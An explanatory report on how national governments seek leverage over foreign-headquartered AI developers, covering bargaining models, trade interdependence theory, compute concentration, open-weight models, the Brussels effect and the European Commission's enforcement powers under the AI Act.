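# How national governments seek leverage over foreign-headquartered AI developers

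## What leverage over a foreign AI developer is and where the developers sit

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all of them are headquartered in the United States or China. People and businesses use the models almost everywhere, so most governments want things from companies based abroad: safety tests, accident reports, early access for government experts, and occasionally the removal of a product. The US and Chinese governments are in the same position with each other's companies.

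Governments have tried to influence foreign AI developers by setting conditions on selling into their markets, giving orders to local cloud companies and app stores, restricting the supply of chips, working with regulators abroad, pressuring founders and investors, and working through the developer's home government. The results have been uneven, and explaining them takes some theory about why a company in one country would obey a government in another.

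### Home, host and supplier states

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Its home state is the country where it has its headquarters. The United States is the home state of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the United States used that position in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

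A host state is one where a foreign developer sells, operates or keeps assets. The European Union acts as one large host state when it applies its 2024 AI Act to models that American companies offer in Europe. A supplier state has legal control over an input that a foreign developer needs. For Chinese developers, the supplier state is the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

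One government can have different roles with different companies, and its role determines what it can threaten to do. A home state can give orders to the people who run the company, a host state can close its market, and a supplier state can withhold the input it provides.

In return for not doing these things, some governments want safety duties, such as a risk assessment before a model goes on sale. Some want information, above all prompt reports of serious incidents. Others want access, which can mean that government testers see a model early or that the country's own businesses can count on buying it. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might suddenly become unavailable. A government may also want the developer to withdraw a service from its territory or deny a capability to a rival state.

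Most of the safety and information demands are still closer to requests than to orders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of them had provisions in at least three of four areas: duties to assess severe risks, model evaluation, prohibitions, and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample legally required the company that builds a model to evaluate it.

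### Two conditions for leverage

Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct by making refusal cost it more than compliance. Two inequalities capture most of it.

Start with the developer. Let *p* be the probability that the state carries out its threat if the developer refuses, *L* the loss the developer would then suffer, and *C* the cost of complying. The developer complies if

*p* × *L* > *C*

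Now the state. Let *B* be what the state gains from compliance and *K* what it loses by carrying out the threat. The threat is credible if

*B* > *K*

Both are simplifications. The first assumes that a developer can avoid punishment by complying; one that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. In the second, *B* has to measure later gains, because once a developer has refused, the state loses *K* by imposing a ban and gains nothing unless that developer later complies or others learn from the ban. *B* is larger for a state that will make the same demand again next year, with five other companies watching, than for a state settling a single dispute.

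The numbers in this example are invented. A country wants a foreign developer to let the national testing institute examine each new model before release, and it threatens to ban the developer's sales for a year. The ban would cost the developer $400 million in profit, but the developer thinks the chance of a ban is 50 percent, since a court or an election could prevent it. The expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.5 × $400 million, or $200 million. Compliance would cost $120 million in staff time and delayed launches, so the developer complies. The threat is only narrowly credible, because the government values the access at $300 million and a ban would cost the country's own businesses $250 million.

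Suppose instead that the country's banks and hospitals have built the model into their daily systems, so that a ban would cost the country $600 million rather than $250 million. The market is the same size, and the developer would still lose $400 million from a ban. But a ban would now cost the state twice what it would gain from compliance, and the developer can see that. If that lowers the developer's estimate of *p* below 0.3 ($120 million divided by $400 million), refusing becomes cheaper than complying and the threat fails.

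Heavy use of a foreign model raises *L*, which helps the host government, but it also raises *K*, which hurts it. The number of users in a country is therefore a weaker measure of leverage than one might expect.

The inequalities also show how a government can increase its leverage. It can raise *p* by writing penalties into law so that officials have less room to back down. It can raise *L* by acting together with other countries, lower *C* by asking for less, or lower *K* by preparing a fallback before making the threat.

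### Asymmetric interdependence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the comparison between *L* and *K* for trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), long before anyone applied it to software. Every sovereign state can interrupt its own imports and exports. How much power this gives it depends on how badly the trading partner would suffer and how hard it would be for the partner to find other buyers or suppliers. In the 1930s, Germany bought so much of what south-eastern Europe exported that the sellers had few other buyers to turn to.

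Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper by David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton that tests Hirschman's predictions on modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The paper studies trade between states, so the result applies only loosely to AI companies, but it is evidence against using market size as a proxy for leverage.

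The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye turned the idea into a general account of power. In their sense, interdependence exists only where cutting or changing a tie would cause significant losses. A country that imports all its oil depends on those imports in a way that a country importing the same value of perfume does not. Interdependence is asymmetric when one side would lose less than the other, and that side can use the difference in bargaining. *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, applies this to dealings between governments and multinational companies as well as between states.

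Keohane and Nye's most useful distinction is between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the cost an outside change imposes before anyone has altered policy in response, and vulnerability is the cost that remains after they have. If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, a price rise hits both equally at first, but a country that can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost is far less vulnerable than one that can't. Import shares alone measure only sensitivity. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore for aluminium, but Keohane and Nye point out that this figure means little until one knows what substitutes would cost.

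The American grain trade with the Soviet Union shows that a country can be sensitive to a trading relationship without being very vulnerable in it. Soviet purchases between 1972 and 1975 drove up American grain prices, so the United States was clearly sensitive. But it had tolerable alternatives to selling, such as storing the grain or giving more food aid, while the Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Washington therefore had the stronger bargaining position, provided, according to Keohane and Nye, that it kept control of its own policy and did not hand it to the groups that profited from the trade.

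For AI, the distinction applies in both directions. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work stopped in the middle of tasks, which showed their sensitivity. Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, so the episode is of little use for judging vulnerability, which would depend on how fast those businesses could have moved to another developer's model.

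A developer that loses a national market can also adjust. It loses the subscriptions at once, but AI computing capacity has been scarce, so it may be able to sell the same capacity in another country. If so, the revenue figures overstate the lasting *L* by an amount only the developer knows.

Keohane and Nye give the example of an oil company bargaining with a host government. A concession agreement might let the company set output and price, but only until the government decides it can bear the consequences of rewriting the agreement on its own. A frontier AI developer can leave the host much less to seize, because it can serve the country from data centres abroad, whereas the oil company's wells were on the host's territory.

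None of this predicts who wins a given dispute. Keohane and Nye treat asymmetry as a first approximation of each side's bargaining advantage, but warn that results can differ considerably from what each side's resources would suggest. The weaker side may care more about the outcome and tolerate more hardship. A smaller state may also be more united than a large one whose agencies and industries want different things. A coerced state will ordinarily look for another supplier, but it can respond much more severely. The United States exploited Japan's dependence on imports with an embargo in 1940–41, and Japan responded by attacking Pearl Harbor.

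### Where the developers and the computing power are

Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The American frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

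The nearest candidates elsewhere are Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, but Schwab and colleagues put both below the frontier as of 30 July 2026. They use the threshold in a 2025 Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations, and they rely on outside estimates of how much computing each company used. A fixed threshold is a rough guide, because the computing needed to reach a given performance keeps falling (by half about every eight months, on an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite). Still, no other country seems a better candidate than France or Canada for a third home state.

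Compute, the computing power used to train or run models, is about as concentrated. CNAS puts 90 percent of the compute needed for frontier AI in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent.

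That estimate is less well supported than its popularity suggests, because it comes from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* database, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. Epoch believed the overall distribution was broadly representative, but has since retired the database. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese entries as a lower bound because coverage was limited and China discloses little.

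A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It seems safest to say that the two countries together hold between 80 and 90 percent. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

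A government can reach a data centre through the company that owns it, as well as through its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, found that American and Chinese companies operate "more than 90 percent" of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. This figure counts data centres rather than compute, so it is not comparable with Epoch AI's. The same research found that only 32 countries host such centres.

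One company can own an AI chip that another uses, and the chip can be in a different country from both. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database leaves out location because a company may build its data centres abroad, and the big cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own hardware. If an Anthropic model runs on Amazon's hardware in Frankfurt, German law applies to the data centre and American law applies to both companies.

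AI chips pass through companies in several countries before they reach a data centre. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Factories in Taiwan make most of the cutting-edge chips. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the finished hardware, and cloud companies install it in data centres and rent it out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also includes networking and energy in the hardware layer, and talent and capital in the wider system.

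At each of these steps, some state has legal control over something that developers elsewhere need. The United States has such control at several steps. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 percent of the national AI infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, even though these projects are meant to make countries more independent. But the United States also relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

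China is the clearest case of the gap between sensitivity and vulnerability. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese developers therefore have an alternative to American chips, but so far nowhere near enough of it to replace them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

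### What open-weight release changes

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. The developer can therefore cut off access, and so can a government with authority over the developer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, alter it, and keep it permanently.

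Governments and large companies can obtain "suitable hardware" for the largest models, but most households can't. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips, and answering questions requires additional memory.

A published model gives a host state a fallback and so lowers *K*, what the host loses by carrying out a threat against a closed developer. It also protects the host from being cut off, since no home state can recall a copy. Many governments have acted on this. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, counted 40 national model projects in spring 2026 that disclosed how they were built, and 23 of them used an existing open-weight model at least in part. By June, CNAS had counted 25 projects that named their base model,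 and 14 of them had used Llama, from the American company Meta.

Evidence on the quality of the fallback is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model, but never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so in about twenty of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to see their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help. An open model may do nearly as well as a closed one for many uses, but it did not for cyber defence in mid-2026.

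Publishing a model also takes leverage away from regulators. A government that wants a safety fix can press a closed developer to change the model on its servers. It can't change thousands of downloaded copies this way, and users can train the safeguards out of them. The government can then influence only the next release. The developer's home state can influence that release too. Beijing could tell Chinese developers to stop publishing, which would leave countries that had relied on their models with ageing copies.

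### Competing models of state power

Scholars disagree about which of these dependencies matters most. Five models are worth keeping apart, each with an observation that would count in its favour:

- Market access: a state's power depends on the value of the customers and territory it can close off, as Samuel Huntington argued in 1973 and as theorists of the Brussels effect (the spread of EU rules abroad through companies that prefer a single standard) argue now, and we should see developers accept from large markets what they refuse to small ones.
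- Network chokepoints: power belongs to states with authority over a point that others cannot easily bypass, which is the core of Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence, and a country with few AI customers but an essential input would then get results that a bigger market could not.
- Intermediaries: a state governs a distant company through the cloud providers, app stores and other businesses within its reach, so a service should change or vanish after an order to one of them even where the developer itself has refused.
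- Regulator alliances: overlapping national rules let officials and private groups join forces across borders and change policy at home, as Farrell and Newman's new interdependence approach holds, and the telling case would be a developer that adopts a shared test although no single government had threatened it.
- Corporate power: developers hold capabilities and money that governments need, and governments that soften their demands after a developer threatens to leave, or after its home state takes its side, would be evidence for this view.

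## Access to a national market as a bargaining tool

Companies that operate abroad need governments to let them in. Samuel Huntington based a theory on this in *Transnational Organizations in World Politics* (1973), when some commentators expected multinational companies to outgrow the nation-state. His theory covered large, centrally directed organisations that carry out one specialised task across many borders, such as "producing copper, delivering bombs, saving souls".

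All multinationals need access to territory, which governments control almost exclusively. As multinationals multiply, more of them want to enter the same countries, so access becomes more valuable. On this view, their growth can strengthen states, including poor ones, because a government with little else to bargain with can still decide who enters and on what terms.

An AI developer that serves a country from abroad still needs customers there who are legally allowed to pay it, and usually some local staff and business partners. The country's government has authority over all of these. An open-weight developer that earns nothing in the country may need none of them, and in that case Huntington's argument mostly does not apply.

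A government can also demand more in return for access to its market when more developers want it. If five closed models are about equally good, the government can turn one away with little harm to its own businesses. A developer whose model is far ahead of the others has more bargaining power, because those businesses would have no close substitute.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected that Huntington's definition of his subject grouped the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the US government's aid agency and the World Bank with private companies, the Ford Foundation and the Catholic Church. All are bureaucracies that work across borders, but several of Huntington's claims fit only the private ones. He wrote that such organisations do not usually try to change the balance of power inside the host society, which is hard to believe of the CIA. He also expected them to hand their country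 branches to local managers, but offered no evidence that the CIA or the aid agency was doing so.

The objection also applies to AI. A host government bargaining with Anthropic or DeepSeek has to judge to what extent it is really bargaining with the US or Chinese government, and a theory that groups companies with government agencies does not help it do that.

The objection comes from *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974), which is mainly about a different complication, that governments often do not act as single units. Agencies pursue their own policies and deal directly with their counterparts abroad. A data-protection authority may want to suspend a chatbot that the economics ministry wants every small business to use, and a developer that knows this will take the threat of suspension less seriously.

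### Why large markets get more

Every state controls access to its territory, but access to some territories is worth far more than access to others. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the size of a state's internal market largely determines its power over international rules. Foreign companies and governments will adjust to a large market's rules rather than lose sales there. A large market also has more suppliers of its own, so its government loses less by shutting out a foreign one. In the terms used earlier, size raises *L*, the developer's loss, and lowers *K*, the state's loss.

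When Drezner wrote, only the United States and the European Union qualified as great powers by this measure. Each had a market of more than $10 trillion, and together they took 41 percent of the world's imports. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he argued that effective global rules exist if and only if the great powers agree. Whether they agree depends largely on adjustment costs, the burden that changing the rules would put on each power's own companies and voters. In one of his cases of failure, genetically modified food, the Americans and the Europeans each kept their own rules and tried to recruit other countries to them.

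AI looks like another such case. *The Washington Effect*, from the transatlantic-relations think tank CEPA, describes how the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's safety mandate in 2025 and told agencies to avoid rules that might impede innovation. European leaders who feared falling behind then called for a pause in the EU's AI Act. Drezner's theory would predict separate American and European rules, each effective mainly at home. The EU also has a disadvantage it did not have with food, because most of the developers it wants to regulate are headquartered in the United States.

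China's large market gives its government little leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company offers its services in mainland China, so the government cannot threaten them with the loss of sales there.

### The Brussels effect

Under Drezner's theory a company follows European rules in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out to explain why companies often follow them everywhere else too, and named this the Brussels effect. People now use the phrase for three different things, going by the breakdown in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*. EU law may itself apply to companies abroad, foreign legislatures may copy it, or companies may adopt it worldwide without any other government asking. Bradford's theory of market power is about the last of these, and she gives five conditions for it:

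- The jurisdiction has a large market.
- Its officials have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
- It chooses rules stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. (Capital can move, which is why strict financial rules spread less easily.)
- The company's product or conduct is not divisible between markets.

The EU meets most of these conditions for AI, though there is some doubt about the second. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026, and in September the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) told clients that many of the issues most important to AI providers remained unclear. The fourth condition holds well because the Act applies to models that a company offers in the EU, so the company cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters.

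The fifth is where the argument lies, and it comes down to a comparison. Suppose that a company has already decided to stay in the EU and obey the strict rule there. Let *D* be the cost of keeping separate versions for the EU and for everywhere else, and *E* the cost of extending the strict rule to the other markets, including any sales lost there. The company applies the strict rule everywhere if

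*D* > *E*

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 before ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung judged that large American technology companies were particularly likely to apply EU rules worldwide if the EU's AI Act classed their systems as high-risk. The economist Joel Christoph argued the opposite in an April 2026 piece, summarised by Schwab and colleagues. He argued that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which they had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, a developer can use the same trained model in every market and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum.

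M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research group that works on AI safety in the global South, argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Each can be right about a different requirement. The figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

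| EU requirement | Separate versions (*D*) | Extending the rule (*E*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give customers a full risk report | 2 | 15 | Europe only |
| Train the model to refuse certain biology questions | 60 | 20 | Worldwide |
| Block the same questions with a filter outside the model | 5 | 20 | Europe only |

In the first row, Christoph's case, a second set of documents costs almost nothing, whereas publishing the full report everywhere would inform rivals and give material to people suing the company. In the second row, Iradukunda's case, a second model needs its own training, testing and maintenance, which costs more than the company would lose in sales to researchers who wanted those answers.

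The third row poses a difficulty for Iradukunda's argument. The European rule has the same purpose as the one in the second row, but the developer complies by screening requests with a separate program, which it can turn on for European traffic alone. So a rule that specifies a result may have less effect abroad than one that specifies how the model must be trained.

*D* is also mostly a fixed cost, while lost sales grow with the business. If the company's sales outside Europe quadrupled, *E* in the second row would rise to 80, and a separate European model would become the cheaper choice. The Brussels effect should therefore weaken as the rest of the world buys more AI.

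The amount of notice developers get also matters. Separating users by nationality should be one of the inexpensive problems in the third row, yet Anthropic could not do it at short notice in June 2026. Developers that have since built the means to sort users by country will spend less to comply with the next rule that divides users this way.

Christoph and Iradukunda partly agree. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where mitigation may eventually mean changing the model, and thinks EU requirements could shape practice there if officials specify them early enough. The code also includes a good deal of testing, which doesn't fully fit either position. A developer that tests a model for the EU then knows the results for the same model it sells in Brazil, but it can still decline to show them to the Brazilian government.

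Even paperwork might spread to other countries if it were easy to reuse. In an earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) proposed a standard summary for every safety evaluation. It would list the model version, the testers' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read the European summary and decide whether to accept it, without ordering new tests. In the first row of the table, this might cut *E* from 15 to 1, below the cost of a second set of documents.

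Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries with industrial ambitions may prefer their own tests, even if they cost more, because the tests build local expertise.

Other legislatures have been slow to copy the AI Act, so its spread depends more on companies applying its rules abroad. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Peru, which already had two AI laws, was notably enthusiastic. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's international role is better described by "experimentalist" governance than by Bradford's theory. Under experimentalist governance, regulators set broad aims and revise the detailed rules as they learn from practice and from one another. That seems to fit the Act, whose rules are still unfinished, but it also means that companies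 do not yet have much of a fixed standard to apply abroad.

### Comply, evade or leave

The Brussels effect depends on the company obeying the rule in the market that imposed it, but the company has other choices. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes a strategic problem in which governments compete with each other through their rules and companies look for the best response. A company's contest with a single government can end in no regulation, compliance, evasion or exit.

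A simple version has two moves. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, the developer picks the cheapest of three options:

- complying, which costs *C*
- evading the rule, which costs *q* × *F*, where *q* is the chance of punishment and *F* is the penalty
- leaving the market, which costs *L*

In the earlier invented example, the developer would pay $120 million to comply and lose $400 million by leaving. Suppose the penalty for evasion is $1 billion, but the developer thinks it has only a 10 percent chance of paying it. The expected cost of evasion is then $100 million, so the developer evades. If the regulator hires better investigators and the developer's estimate rises to 15 percent, the expected cost rises to $150 million and the developer complies.

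If the government then adds demands until compliance costs $450 million, and the chance of punishment rises to 50 percent, evasion would cost $500 million. Leaving costs less than either, so the developer leaves. The strong enforcement that made a moderate rule work drives the company out when the rule is extreme.

A government that can predict how a developer will respond to a rule will pass it only if it prefers the likely response to having no rule. A country can therefore end up without regulation even when its officials want it, because they expect the developer to leave and the loss to hurt domestic businesses too badly. Such cases are almost impossible to count because nothing visible happens.

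Evasion is probably more common than formal refusal. A 2026 guest article in EuroProspects notes that after eight years of the GDPR, nearly three-quarters of data-protection professionals expected an investigation to find violations. Its author thinks the AI Act will fare worse with open models, since regulators cannot independently check what developers write in their documents. An offshore developer that gives its model away has no European revenue to lose and perhaps no European assets to seize, so both *L* and the realistic value of *F* are close to zero.

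Lancieri sees a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation when several governments set different rules. Companies can arrange their business to fall under the lightest rules (arbitrage), but they also have to meet many conflicting requirements (fragmentation), which raises the cost of compliance in each country. Similar countries may respond by forming clubs with common rules. Drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, Lancieri expects national interests to hinder such clubs and push governments towards isolation.

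A government's leverage also depends on the number of developers. The Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) that a state can monitor a few powerful companies more easily than many small ones, but that powerful companies bargain with it on more equal terms and may capture it. If three companies supply the best models, a government has some reason to take seriously a threat by any one of them to leave.

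### Delays, withdrawals and threats

Developers have held back products from national markets many times, and the record is more favourable to governments than the companies' public complaints suggest. The record is an imperfect guide, however, because companies choose which reason to give for a delay and may blame regulation when the product is unfinished. Companies that comply quietly from the start also receive no news coverage.

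Italy was the first big test. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Italian state was divided over the order, which Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called disproportionate. The authority still got most of what it asked for. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age check for Italians. These changes were also divisible in the way Christoph describes, since OpenAI offered the form across Europe but limited the age check to Italy.

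A regulator can sometimes get a developer to change a product before launch. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. It planned to launch there in June, then postponed after the Irish data-protection authority said it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU in July with more information for users and more controls, and agreed to report back to the authority after three months.

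Meta resisted for longer. In June 2024, at the Irish authority's request, it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts and postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. A month later it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. It still planned to release them in the United Kingdom, which had nearly the same data-protection law. This suggests that Meta was more concerned about uncertainty over how EU officials would apply the law than about the law's wording.

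Meta's AI assistant launched in the EU in March 2025, in a reduced, text-only form. Meta began training on European posts that May, after giving users clearer notice and an easier way to object. Both sides had compromised, since European regulators had by then accepted that a company could train on personal data without asking each person for consent.

From September 2024, Meta refused to license its multimodal Llama models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta kept this exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta earned little directly from the free models, so it lost little by withholding them. The exclusion mainly hurt European developers who wanted to build with the models.

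Brazil got a similar result from Meta with a smaller market. In July 2024 its data-protection authority banned Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a daily fine for noncompliance. Two weeks later, Meta switched off its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. Market size was only part of the reason Brazil got these terms in two months. The demand was also easy to meet and resembled what Meta already faced in Europe, which both lowered *C*.

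Apple won no obvious concession from the EU by delaying its Apple Intelligence features there. In June 2024 it said it would hold them back because the EU's digital competition rules might force it to open its devices in ways that weakened security. It released them on European iPhones at the end of March 2025, less than two weeks after the European Commission ordered it to open more iPhone functions to rival devices.

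Threats to leave a market altogether are harder to assess. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He objected in particular to a draft that might have classed models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later, after criticism from European politicians, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

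The final Act put general-purpose models under separate duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. Altman's threat explains little of this, because Parliament's committees had already voted for a separate approach two weeks before he spoke. The French, German and Italian governments later pressed for an even lighter approach, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

A dispute over news in Canada provides a clear case of exit. In June 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers for linking to their articles. Meta and Google both said they would remove news from their Canadian services. Meta did so that August, but Google settled in November for about 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Removing news would have hurt Google much more than Meta, because news was a small part of what people looked at on Facebook, whereas a search engine that can't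 show news is visibly worse.

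## How the European Union enforces its AI Act against American developers

The EU's AI Act is broader than Canada's news law, which dealt with one activity of two companies. The Act sets conditions for offering any general-purpose AI model in a market of about 450 million people. The term covers models that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. These rules have applied to developers since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later, and its AI Office sent the first formal demands within four weeks.

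### Which foreign developers the Act covers

*Article 2*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, whether or not it charges. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Act therefore covers both a San Francisco company that sells access to business customers in Lyon and a Hangzhou company that lets Europeans download its model for free.

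The Act applies to a foreign AI system, a finished product that a company builds from a model, if someone uses the system's output in the EU, even if the company never sold the system there. It has no equivalent clause for models. A developer that keeps a model for its own researchers in California has not placed it on the EU market, and this gap became important in 2026.

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before entering the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. Officials can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

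A representative may not do that often to a client that chose it and pays it. The requirement also adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because officials could contact their Irish subsidiaries anyway. It matters more for a developer with no European office. Providers of free, fully open models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

### The duties and the code of practice

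Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A provider that first offered its model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

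Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The provider must notify the AI Office of such a model without delay, according to EUbusiness's account of the Commission's guidelines. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on, as summarised in Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes cyber offence and loss of control over the model.

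Article 55 leaves most details open, including how much testing is enough and how fast a report must arrive. The voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, specifies many of these details. For example, a company that signs the code must make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

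OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The European Commission says that "most" providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are carrying it out.

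The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and that signing one creates no presumption that a company complies with the law. Providers can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but the Commission can decide that a company followed the code badly or that a risk outside it needed attention. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must convince the AI Office that its own methods meet them.

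The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. This makes Meta's refusal safer, at least in that the Commission can no longer use that power against it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which its staff and the developer's staff review the developer's safety practices. These began in 2025, before the Commission could compel anyone to attend. It now has formal powers to use when these meetings are not enough.

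The Commission's mildest enforcement power is a request for information. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the possible fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum as one that breaches a safety duty.

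If a company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also tell the company to switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test. Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, while Anthropic was still undecided about offering access to its Mythos model, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*.

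The Commission can require a provider to meet a duty it has neglected or to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, and it can make commitments the provider offers legally binding. The most drastic measure is to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to require the provider to withdraw or recall it. Recalling a closed model mostly means cutting off European accounts.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market by interim order, even before it opens proceedings, if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. The Act's own list of measures does not mention interim orders, so a developer would probably ask the EU's Court of Justice whether an implementing regulation can create them.

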